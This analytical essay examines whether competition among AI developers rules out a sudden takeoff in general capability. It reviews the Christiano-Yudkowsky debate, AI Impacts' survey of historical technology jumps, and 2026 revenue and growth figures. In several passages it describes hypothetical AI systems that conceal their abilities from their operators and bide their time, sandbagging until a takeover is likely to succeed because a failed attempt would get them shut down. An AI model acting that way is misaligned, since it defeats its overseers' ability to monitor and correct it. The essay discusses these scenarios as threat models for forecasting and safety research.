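# Does competition among AI developers rule out a sudden jump in general capability?

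## The argument that competition keeps AI progress gradual

People who study the future of AI have disagreed for almost two decades about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive. They disagree about the path of general capability, which is how well one AI system does across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks its makers never had in mind. Some researchers expect general capability to improve in small steps, while others think one system could be far more capable than any before it. Both groups use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and they call a takeoff slow or fast depending on how abrupt it is.

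One of the main arguments that AI progress will be gradual comes from economics. If many well-funded groups are trying to improve the same thing, they will make the easy gains as soon as those gains appear, leaving no enormous one to find later. Since many well-funded groups are trying to improve AI, proponents conclude that a sudden leap to powerful general AI is unlikely.

What hangs on this is mostly warning time. In a gradual takeoff, governments and companies would watch AI change one thing after another, and researchers could try out safety methods on systems slightly below human level. A sudden takeoff would leave everyone with whatever they had prepared in advance. The blogger Scott Alexander draws that contrast in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute. There is also the matter of who ends up in charge. According to AI Impacts'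 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 page from a research group that looks to the history of technology for hints about AI, a single party could arguably not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else without some large jump along the way. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

### From Hanson to Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began the argument in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the book in which they later reprinted the posts, gives the central question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Dai and Crowley write in the book that the two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and that Hanson returned to the subject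 in 2014.

Hanson's argument rested on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He thinks innovation is mostly not lumpy. As evidence, he says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not lumpy in any field, and that the literature on innovation finds many small advances and occasionally a few bigger ones. He was still making this argument in 2019, when he wrote in Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* that it made a sudden takeoff from one small system unlikely.

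That argument relies on how things usually go without explaining why they go that way, so a skeptic can always answer that AI is the exception. Alexander also notes that Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, a prediction that has held up poorly.

This argument appeared in two places in February 2018, in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and on AI Impacts' page on jumps. Grace (2018) remarks in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the post announcing the page, that Christiano had "basically the same idea at the same time". Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

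Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff Speeds* section by section on 14 September 2021, and then he and Christiano argued in a chat channel until past midnight. Yudkowsky called the essay "one very long filibuster" on behalf of smooth progress, and Christiano said Yudkowsky's model of the end stage seemed crazy. But in the exchange both had to state assumptions that the earlier pieces had mostly left unsaid.

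### What counts as a jump

A metric is any quantity that one can plot over time to show progress, such as a test score, a price or a speed. A jump is an advance that puts a metric far above what its past trend predicted. AI Impacts uses the word "discontinuity" for this and measures it in years of past progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since the last value)

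AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a survey of past technologies, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it skips. In its invented example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 today. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The survey classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large.

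How far ahead of its time a jump appears depends heavily on how the earlier trend is drawn. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was some 400 years early. But British warships of the period had been growing on a curve that kept steepening, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early. AI Impacts uses judgment in such cases, and calls a jump "robust" only if it falls clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

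A second oddity of measuring jumps in years of past progress is that a year represents a large improvement in a fast-moving field such as AI. If a metric has been doubling every year, a tenfold improvement overnight counts as a jump of a little over three years. A survey with a ten-year cutoff would leave it out, even though people who lived through it might consider it sudden.

Progress without jumps can still be fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every spot is close in height to the spots a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down. He is describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Davidson's forecast does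 not require a jump. Nor does a self-improvement loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. AI Impacts concedes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but says it could look much like one to the people living through it.

The size of one developer's lead is a separate question from whether progress is gradual. If progress is smooth but fast enough, a company six months ahead of its rivals could hold an overwhelming advantage. A company could also make a sudden jump that its rivals copy within weeks. Competition is not especially good at closing leads either. Yudkowsky asked how the chipmaker Nvidia could charge what Christiano put at a tenfold markup on its processors. Christiano said he expected rivals to erode the markup, but admitted that he had expected Google to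 compete harder than it did and that his own bet against Nvidia had lost over the previous year. Grace thinks a small group could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considers it less likely.

### The argument step by step

Christiano starts by observing that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have one that is slightly less intelligent.

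He then claims that the worse version would be almost as useful, bringing growth nearly as fast and military power nearly as great. Part of his reason is that designers aim at usefulness from the start. If universality, the capacity to go on learning until a system can do anything, turns out to be very valuable, designers will want it as early as they can get it and will accept higher costs or lower speed to have it. The first universal systems would therefore be weak and expensive.

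AI Impacts makes a related point about copying. Copying can amplify a jump in capability that has already happened somewhere else, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to duplicate, so a new audio player can go onto every machine at once, but on each machine it replaces an audio player that was only slightly worse. The first human-level AI might also spread overnight, but if it were only slightly better than the AI it replaced, the jump in capability would still be small.

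If the worse version is nearly as useful, it is worth nearly as much, and that draws in people and money. Christiano gives the example of a developer who can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he says, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that would merely transform the world, because they would have earned six months of absurd profits. In 2021 he estimated that roughly $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and ten times that on computer hardware, and he expected spending to be something more like trillions by the time AI was automating its own research.

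The argument depends on the claim that the more people have already searched for improvements, the fewer large, easy gains remain. Christiano accepts that single projects can leap. A team's system may be useless until somebody tells them about a training trick, and then it suddenly runs well. He thinks this "will happen all the time for individual AI projects" but won't happen to the best systems in the world, because the teams behind those have already found the easy improvements. His rule of thumb is that research should rarely produce something worth far more than it cost. A tenfold return does not surprise him in a case that somebody selected because it worked well, but a much larger return would.

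Alexander explains the same idea with a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its engineers keep improving its products, but it sells almost none. When the chief executive remembers sales, its sales rise from near zero to millions of units overnight. To an outsider, this looks like a miraculous gain in capability. It can only happen at a company whose chief executive has ignored profit for years, but AI companies care about profit.

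The argument therefore gives reason to expect gradual progress only on contested metrics, meaning metrics that several well-funded groups are trying to improve at the same time. Christiano agrees. He says his view predicts that people can improve a thing more easily when nobody has spent much on it yet, so an abrupt advance in a neglected area of AI wouldn't count against it. This is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, because a defender can always say after a jump that the area must have been neglected. A jump counts against the argument only if there is independent evidence that people were spending heavily and trying hard beforehand.

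### The gun that is worth a hundred times more

An obvious objection is that a small improvement can sometimes make a technology far more valuable. Boats improve a little every year, and one year they can reach the next island. The level of performance where this happens is called a payoff threshold, and it seems that smooth technical progress across one should produce a jump in value.

AI Impacts thinks the opposite, and illustrates this with guns. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Below that threshold, extra speed helps only slightly. If an ordinary gun is worth 1 and costs about 1 to make, a maker who passes the threshold can charge close to 100. Makers can therefore profit from the fast gun even if each one costs nearly 100 to make, so they will pursue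 it long before anyone can build it cheaply.

On the day the fast gun appears, speed jumps from 100 to 500 metres per second. If speed had been rising by four metres per second a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), that is about a century of progress at once. Value for money barely changes, because the buyer used to pay 1 for something worth 1 and now pays nearly 100 for something worth 100. As the fast gun later gets cheaper, value for money improves at the ordinary pace of manufacturing improvements.

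Competition, then, should smooth the return on effort, but it does not keep every metric smooth. It may even cause jumps in technical metrics, because it directs money toward thresholds. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and says it does not know how well supported the argument is. Its one supporting example is nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

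The example assumes that makers know the threshold exists and roughly where it is. If nobody suspects that 500 is special, nobody pays to get there early. The example also uses the cost per gun, whereas much of the cost of AI comes before the first copy exists, so the balance has to be between total research spending and total returns. Finally, competition smooths value for money, which matters to buyers, but the danger to someone in front of the gun depends on the speed of the bullet, however much the gun cost. Value for money may well be the wrong metric for questions about danger.

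### How often technologies have jumped

The theory needs historical evidence, which AI Impacts has tried to supply. In 2018, the group reported on its website that jumps of more than about ten years' worth of progress seem to be rare. It had verified around five, identified several other likely cases, and described the base rate for all technologies as extremely low.

That count deliberately excludes contrived or very narrow metrics, as well as metrics that nobody is trying to do well on, which could shoot up if a rich person took an interest. It also excludes the first entry in any series. When a scooter factory opens, for example, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one, which on this measure is infinitely many years of progress. A critic could say that this last exclusion throws away the case at issue, because the first AGI would be the first entry in a new series. AI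 Impacts replies that anything important about a new technology should also show up in some broader, older metric. It finds it hard to imagine an AI with a new trait that revolutionizes the economy without causing a jump in, say, the ability to turn resources into profit.

The larger survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs. AI Impacts found at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of the 38 trends, and at least one of more than a hundred years in 15. Many of these jumps were in trends that were fairly irregular, and the survey found only ten events that produced a jump both large and robust. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

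Katja Grace, who led the research for *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), came away thinking that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". The paper reports that a trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, but that such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Which rate suits AI depends on how much progress lies ahead and how quickly it comes. If centuries' worth of progress happens in a few years during takeoff, the annual rate will badly understate the chance of a jump, and a figure closer to 14% is a better starting point. That figure may still be too high, because it comes from trends that the research group suspected of jumping.

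The survey also sorted its metrics by how closely they track the purpose of the activity. A "feature" is good to have but is not the main purpose, like the size of a ship. A "performance" metric approximates the purpose, like the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump over 10 years | Trends with a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
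| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The competition argument predicts this pattern, in which features jump but the things people are after mostly do not. Some of the individual stories also fit. The *Great Eastern* was enormous because its engineer thought an enormous ship would be a good idea, and it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The same post reports no jumps in the three metrics meant to capture overall value, though three is very few, and Grace warns that these were hard to measure and could hide jumps. The survey did not test the argument's central claim, that trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them, and Grace lists this as an open question.

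One of the ten large jumps does not fit the theory well. In 1919 the *Daily Mail* was offering a large cash prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and many competitors prepared to try. Shipping companies had already been competing over crossing speed for some eighty years. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in a converted bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Despite all this competition, the speed record jumped by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the previous rate. Grace's explanation is that aeroplanes had been getting faster every year, but their speed didn't count towards the record until one could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean, so years of steady improvement entered the record at once.

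The survey covered only two trends in AI, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems around 2012, so it provides little evidence about AI. It found no jump of more than ten years in either trend.

### What the argument takes for granted

This argument doesn't rule out a sudden jump, and its proponents never said that it did. AI Impacts calls the matter an open question. It found the arguments for a jump "uncompelling, but not decisively so", and said its view would shift if there had been a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a metric that people were already working to improve. Christiano, whom Astral Codex Ten introduces as the heir to Hanson's gradualism, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

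Yudkowsky had three main replies. First, the quantity that matters for risk may not be the one that companies are improving or that anyone has plotted. Second, a single insight can make a system general, so that it far surpasses others that were nearly identical on paper. Third, the step from chimpanzees to humans shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities. His commentary also lists much of what must be true for the competition argument to work. Together with Christiano's own qualifications, this gives four conditions.

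For competition to keep progress gradual, developers must be competing on the metric that matters. In the discussion under Alexander's post, the writer Gwern pointed to a score that measures how well language models predict words in a standard collection of text. The score had improved smoothly for years, but nobody could tell from it at what value models would become useful. Christiano replied that he would also predict gradual progress on whatever else Yudkowsky picked, whether jobs done, dollars earned or any benchmark that people currently measure. This is a fair challenge, but it does not cover abilities that nobody sells or measures. Skill at hiding one's actions from one's operators figures heavily in Yudkowsky's scenarios, and it is hardly something that companies compete to offer.

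The argument also assumes that many groups are already on the path that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky says that path could be a "secret", a term he borrows from the investor Peter Thiel for an important fact that people could discover but that few know or act on. In that case, somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million, even if many billions were going into neighboring areas of AI. He thinks technology often advances this way, in places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Christiano doubted that AI has such places. He thought it unlikely that a technique would greatly help general problem-solving yet do nothing for everyday commercial AI, "since it's all the same stuff". *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) argues along similar lines that powerful technologies seldom stay secret within one project for long. But a secret in Thiel's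 sense doesn't have to be hidden, and could be in a published paper that nobody follows up. Yudkowsky did allow that the path to AGI might lie in the most heavily funded areas of AI, but he objected to treating that as the default.

The argument requires that developers already spend close to what the expected returns justify. If they spend far less, a rich enough developer can multiply its spending and make many years of progress at once. Christiano accepts this, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of AI research to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect spending to fall short. First, companies commit large sums after an exciting result, and the slightly worse system may not have produced one. Second, regulation keeps moderately capable AI from earning what it could. He said people can already design a vaccine in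 a day but then wait years for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would earn nobody anything.

Finally, the argument requires effects to grow in step with ability. A system with nineteen of the twenty key insights need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10%. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing has every reason to wait, while one that can conceal everything has every reason to act, so the change looks sudden from outside. He also thinks self-improvement has a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out just below a critical point and explodes just above it. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come well before AI that is great at it, with the time research takes to double its speed shrinking from a year to six months to three. Alexander found this more plausible because partial help with research is clearly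 possible, as in laboratories where interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the few problems they cannot. Competition has little effect on whether this last condition holds. Rivals can raise ability smoothly together, but if harm starts at a certain level of ability, having more rivals only means that several companies reach that level at about the same time.

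## World output and AI revenue as measures of progress

Whether AI progress looks gradual depends on the measure used. Christiano chose world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. In *Takeoff Speeds* he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. Astral Codex Ten gives a companion prediction that output will double in eight years before it doubles in two.

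### From 3% growth to 100%

A doubling time is easier to picture as a growth rate.

| Time for output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now grows by 3 to 4% a year. Christiano thinks AI that brings perhaps 50% annual growth will exist before any AI that can bring 100%, probably years before. He would be wrong if growth went straight from 3% to 100%.

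The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one year starts. Without this requirement, the prediction could never fail, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

A comment quoted in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what Christiano's prediction implies about AI itself. It assumes that AI can do anything a person can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI matched human output, AI output was about 1/80 and the total was about 1. The total therefore doubled over those four years, so Christiano's prediction holds in this scenario.

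If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Total output has then grown by roughly a quarter over the previous four years, about half of it from ordinary human growth, so no four-year doubling has come first and Christiano's prediction is wrong. The prediction fails if AI output grows faster than about threefold a year, even if that growth is perfectly steady. A failure would therefore not prove that anything had jumped, because the test measures speed at least as much as smoothness.

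Christiano had good reasons for measuring progress in money. He considers economic output a good indicator of other large effects, including military ones. Many people are also trying to make money, so nobody can dismiss a leap in earnings as progress in a neglected area. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he said the only general way to tell whether people care about an advance is whether it is worth a lot of money. Otherwise, people end up arguing over how hard anyone had been trying in each example, as with the Go program Zen, which was mostly one programmer's work. Money also adds up usefulness across every kind of task, while a test score covers only the tasks on the test.

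### How output could stay on trend until the end

Yudkowsky thinks world output is the wrong thing to measure. He mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He thinks output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, so he expects it to stay on trend until an AI appears whose effects nothing can counteract.

Part of his reason is that doubling the economy would require building and selling things that governments restrict. Countries could already allow open borders and more housing, he says, but have chosen not to, even if both would make the world far richer. An AI that builds houses would face the same laws as a human builder. Perfect translation software would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because they have nothing to do with language. He imagines a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car and could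 also end the world, and he expects the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

He goes further and says that the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. He also says that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling 10% of its transactions a year earlier. If AI follows this pattern, weaker systems will earn little, and then a single system will have an enormous effect.

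The other part of his reason is that an AI not yet capable of succeeding would hide its ability and wait. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity, has an IQ of 200 and believes it needs 800 to build the weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less intelligent than it is. Output grows more slowly than the AI's real ability would allow until the AI acts, and then the effects come all at once. No smaller attack comes first, because an attack that is likely to fail would only get the AI shut down. Yudkowsky compares this to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody had to fly a small plane into a building and kill a hundred people first, and he argues that if somebody had, the world's reaction would not have been a proportionate fraction of its reaction to the later attacks.

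This second argument holds only if an AI has such aims and can hide them. The first argument doesn't depend on that, and only the first is directly relevant to using output as a measure of progress.

In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a related case against using output as a measure of progress. He argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. That point could come well before economic growth speeds up, for instance if AI gained decisive power before companies had put it to work across the economy. He also thought output was a poor guide to other features of a takeoff, such as whether there will be small accidents that serve as warnings and how many projects will be competing.

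Measured output can also understate progress in AI because of how statisticians add it up. Suppose AI makes half of everything people buy ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The same income then buys about 1.8 times as much of a fixed basket of goods. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same income buys about twice as much as it did originally. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do changes measured output by only about a tenth, because the goods that AI did not improve now account for nearly all spending.

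### Products out of nowhere

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that if a system able to end the world can appear suddenly, then products worth $100 billion a year should too. Both would need a large, sudden gain in AI capability, and companies look for profitable uses much harder than anyone looks for ways to end the world. So by the time people have reason to fear a sudden catastrophe, they should already have seen AI make some sudden fortunes.

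He also did not accept that regulation blocks all the useful work. When Yudkowsky asked him where there was room for an AI revolution, he listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He thought it unlikely that every government would block all this, though some might. He said a large effect on output does not need wide adoption, since Google already made up about 1% of the American economy, and it and its peers might reach 10 to 20%.

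Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to prevent sudden fortunes, even from a model that could end the world. This made their views much harder to tell apart in advance. If a theory predicts normal output until everyone dies, every ordinary year fits it equally well, and Christiano rightly told Yudkowsky not to claim credit for such years. But a theory that is hard to test can still be true, and output and revenue are poor warnings of danger if they look normal until it is too late.

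Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, and then one day became willing. In the meantime, AI's ability would build up unused, which makes output a weaker guide to progress. Any rule or habit that limits the use of AI while its ability keeps growing has a similar effect.

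One way to avoid the problem with adoption is to measure what AI could do if people let it. Davidson's forecasting model, set out in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by economic value. An AI driver counts on this measure as soon as it can drive, even if it isn't licensed. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI that can readily do 20% of those tasks. But someone has to judge what AI could readily do, whereas sales appear in a company's accounts. The measure also leaves out anything that nobody pays for. An AI could get much better at hacking, for example, without being able to do any more of the economy's work.

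### The income forecast for Codex

Few of the predictions in the 2021 exchange included numbers. Christiano gave some for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which was new that summer. He said its annual revenue might quickly reach somewhere below $10 million and then double every year.

The forecast rested on Christiano's view that models improve fairly steadily with each doubling in size or year of research, so income jumps only if nobody builds the first version of a product until it is already a very big deal. He thought people build it somewhat earlier, when it is still almost useless, and Codex seemed to him an example. Yudkowsky thought Codex was surprisingly capable when it appeared. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

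Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into a bet. Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else but that" against the path Christiano predicted. He then suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential and lose if it looked jumpier. Neither found a way to quantify "jumpier", and they did not agree on a bet.

If income had started at the full $10 million in 2021 and doubled yearly, it would have reached $320 million in 2026. The closest comparison is Anthropic, a frontier developer whose growth depends heavily on a coding tool called Claude Code. Programmers use it to have the company's models read a codebase, change files and carry out long tasks. 吕 (2026), in *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, calls the tool the core variable in that growth.

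Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Christiano's forecast would be right for this one company only if coding brought in 0.4% of that. If coding brought in a tenth, which is surely too low an estimate, coding revenue would be about 25 times the forecast, a level that Christiano's path reaches in the middle of 2031. His numbers were far too low, though he gave them loosely, as "maybe something like" the path he expected.

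Whether revenue grew smoothly is a separate question. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's revenue for several quarters, and growth rates that can be used to calculate revenue for another. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the comparison used to calculate revenue for the earliest quarter.

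| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth per quarter since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about $0.8 billion | |
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about 70% |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.8 billion | about 84% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | 47% |

Revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. It grew fastest in the spring, by 144% in three months, after growing by about 84% a quarter over the previous half year. On AI Impacts' measure of jumps, with an exponential trend, the spring growth put revenue about six weeks ahead of the trend, far short of the ten-year threshold in the group's survey. Against Christiano's yearly doubling, the full year's growth amounts to 3.6 years of progress in one, or a lead of 2.6 years.

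Christiano was badly wrong about how fast AI revenue would grow, and Yudkowsky would easily have won his "literally anything else" bet. But Christiano was mostly right that growth would be smooth rather than jumpy. Revenue passed through every intermediate level, and no product jumped from nothing to $100 billion a year.

These figures come from one company, so they are limited evidence about the field as a whole. Anthropic took business from rivals as well as finding new customers. 吕 reports that by June 2026, 34.4% of American businesses were paying for Anthropic's products and 32.3% for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had been ahead. Total revenue for the field will therefore have grown more slowly than Anthropic's.

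Revenue can also hide a sudden jump in capability because customers take time to adopt a product. Yudkowsky worried that competition, too, would keep companies' revenue well below what their products are worth. This happens to some extent. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A company in that position could make a much better model and see only part of the improvement in its revenue.

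Another part of the accounts fits Christiano's rule of thumb that research should rarely produce something worth far more than it cost. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but in the third its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, $567 million more than its revenue. This is only a rough check, because expenses include the cost of serving customers and revenue leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew faster than any other in the industry and its costs grew about as fast, which is roughly what one would expect of a contested metric.

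Yudkowsky can fairly answer that coding was his own exception. In 2021 he said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated industry, and he named Codex. Companies don't need a regulator's approval to sell a coding assistant. The growth of AI coding shows that AI can earn a great deal where the law allows, but it doesn't show what will happen with houses and vaccines. For software, though, it weakens his claim about delay, because a developer can sell a new ability almost as soon as it has one.

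### From $100 billion to $1 trillion

Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world leapt from $100 billion of AI research in its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. That exact jump can hardly happen now, because total spending since the field began must be well past $100 billion and no year reached $1 trillion first. Even at the $10 billion a year that Christiano guessed in 2021, the world would have spent another $50 billion on AI research by 2026. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of $28 billion in the middle two quarters of 2026, and although not all of that is research, there are several other large developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's expenses come to $70 billion a year, so about fourteen companies of that size would have to spend everything on research to reach $1 trillion.

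Christiano's condition reflects a worry that spending could grow by a large multiple in a short time, and recent figures are less reassuring on this point. Anthropic's expenses rose by 65% in one quarter, and four quarters like that would multiply them by more than seven. If research makes up even a third of its expenses, the company spends more than twice as much on research as Christiano estimated the whole world did five years earlier.

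Anthropic's plans are larger still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing on top of the commitments in its title. A week later the company put its commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year. Nine companies with similar plans would together spend $1 trillion a year, although much of the money would go on running models for customers.

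Yet these sums arrive over years and in public. Nolan reports that Anthropic currently pays significantly more for computing under short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals, and that the company mainly blamed this for its third-quarter loss. A developer that suddenly wanted ten times as much computing would have to pay such prices on a far larger scale, and might not find enough machines to rent. Scarce hardware makes such a purchase difficult, but it does less to stop a developer from moving machines that already serve its customers to one large experiment.

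Christiano also expected soaring valuations for AI companies to pay for much of the heavy investment in AI, and buyers to bid up the prices of inputs. Both have begun. 吕 wrote that in August 2026 the market expected Anthropic to list its shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. According to 后's summary of the International Monetary Fund's October forecast, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (2026), a rapid rise in the cost of memory chips has started to affect the prices of goods in some advanced economies. Yudkowsky had said that AI revenue and investment in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Annual revenue is still far from that level, but it has moved closer to what Christiano expected.

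High total spending still does not settle how much goes to any particular idea, which was Yudkowsky's point about secrets.

### World growth in 2026

AI has not changed the growth of world output by much. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports growth of 3.5% for 2025 and IMF forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. The IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices, so growth without AI would presumably have been lower.

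So far the boost comes mainly from building AI rather than using it. The Fund thinks investment in AI and its hardware has raised demand, but that it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will follow. South Korea, which exports semiconductors, should grow by 3.3% in 2026. That fits Christiano's list of industries with room to grow, several of which supply data centres. But spending on data centres can raise output for a while even if the AI inside them disappoints, so it is a poor measure of general capability.

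A growth rate of 3.1% is consistent with both views, because Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until a catastrophe and Christiano expects it to leave the trend later. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve, but agreed that if AI clearly caused such growth, events would look much more like Christiano's account.

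AI's own growth rate may be more informative. If AI output kept growing faster than about threefold a year until it rivalled human output, Christiano's prediction would fail even without a sudden jump. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September, well above that threshold. Growth then slowed, with the run rate rising from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, or about 2.4-fold a year. If AI output grew at that pace, the prediction would come true. Revenue is an imperfect proxy for what AI produces, though, and Anthropic's is still less than a thousandth of world output.

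If output grows in 2027 as the Fund forecasts, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2030. Anyone who expects AI to double the economy every year from 2031 must therefore either expect growth that fast from 2028 or expect Christiano's test to fail.

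## From chimpanzees to humans

Nobody can check a forecast of world output until the years it covers arrive, but general intelligence has already appeared once, in the ancestors of modern humans. Yudkowsky treats its arrival as evidence about what could happen with AI. General intelligence came quickly by biological standards, and nothing just before it had remotely similar effects.

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. People in the debate use the chimpanzee as a stand-in for that ancestor, but the match is only rough because chimpanzees have also evolved since then.

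A human brain has a volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 400, a ratio that Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) round to three in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The usual count of genetic differences covers only the DNA that lines up between the two species, where just over 1% of the letters differ. The difference is larger when the rest is included. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome, depending on the species, does not line up one-to-one, and that these gaps affect 5 to 15 times as much DNA as single-letter changes do. Much of this DNA is repetitive, so nobody can tell from these figures how many changes affected the brain.

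Humans and chimpanzees differ far more in their achievements than in their brains. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with sticks, while humans have built nuclear power plants and gone to the Moon. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology humans have, but less than 10% of the impact on the environment. Most of this gap opened in roughly the last 10,000 years, when humans developed farming, writing, science and engineering. That period is about one six-hundredth of the time since the two lineages split.

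### The same brain for handaxes and reactors

To build the first nuclear plant, people had to master nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and thermal engineering. Our ancestors did not need these to survive, so natural selection cannot have produced a separate ability for each. In commentary published with his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky says that selection favoured people who could chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other people. He concludes that brains good enough for those tasks were also good enough to build reactors, once people had added some further ideas. These ideas needed no new brain machinery, so they could spread in a tiny fraction of the time a genetic change takes.

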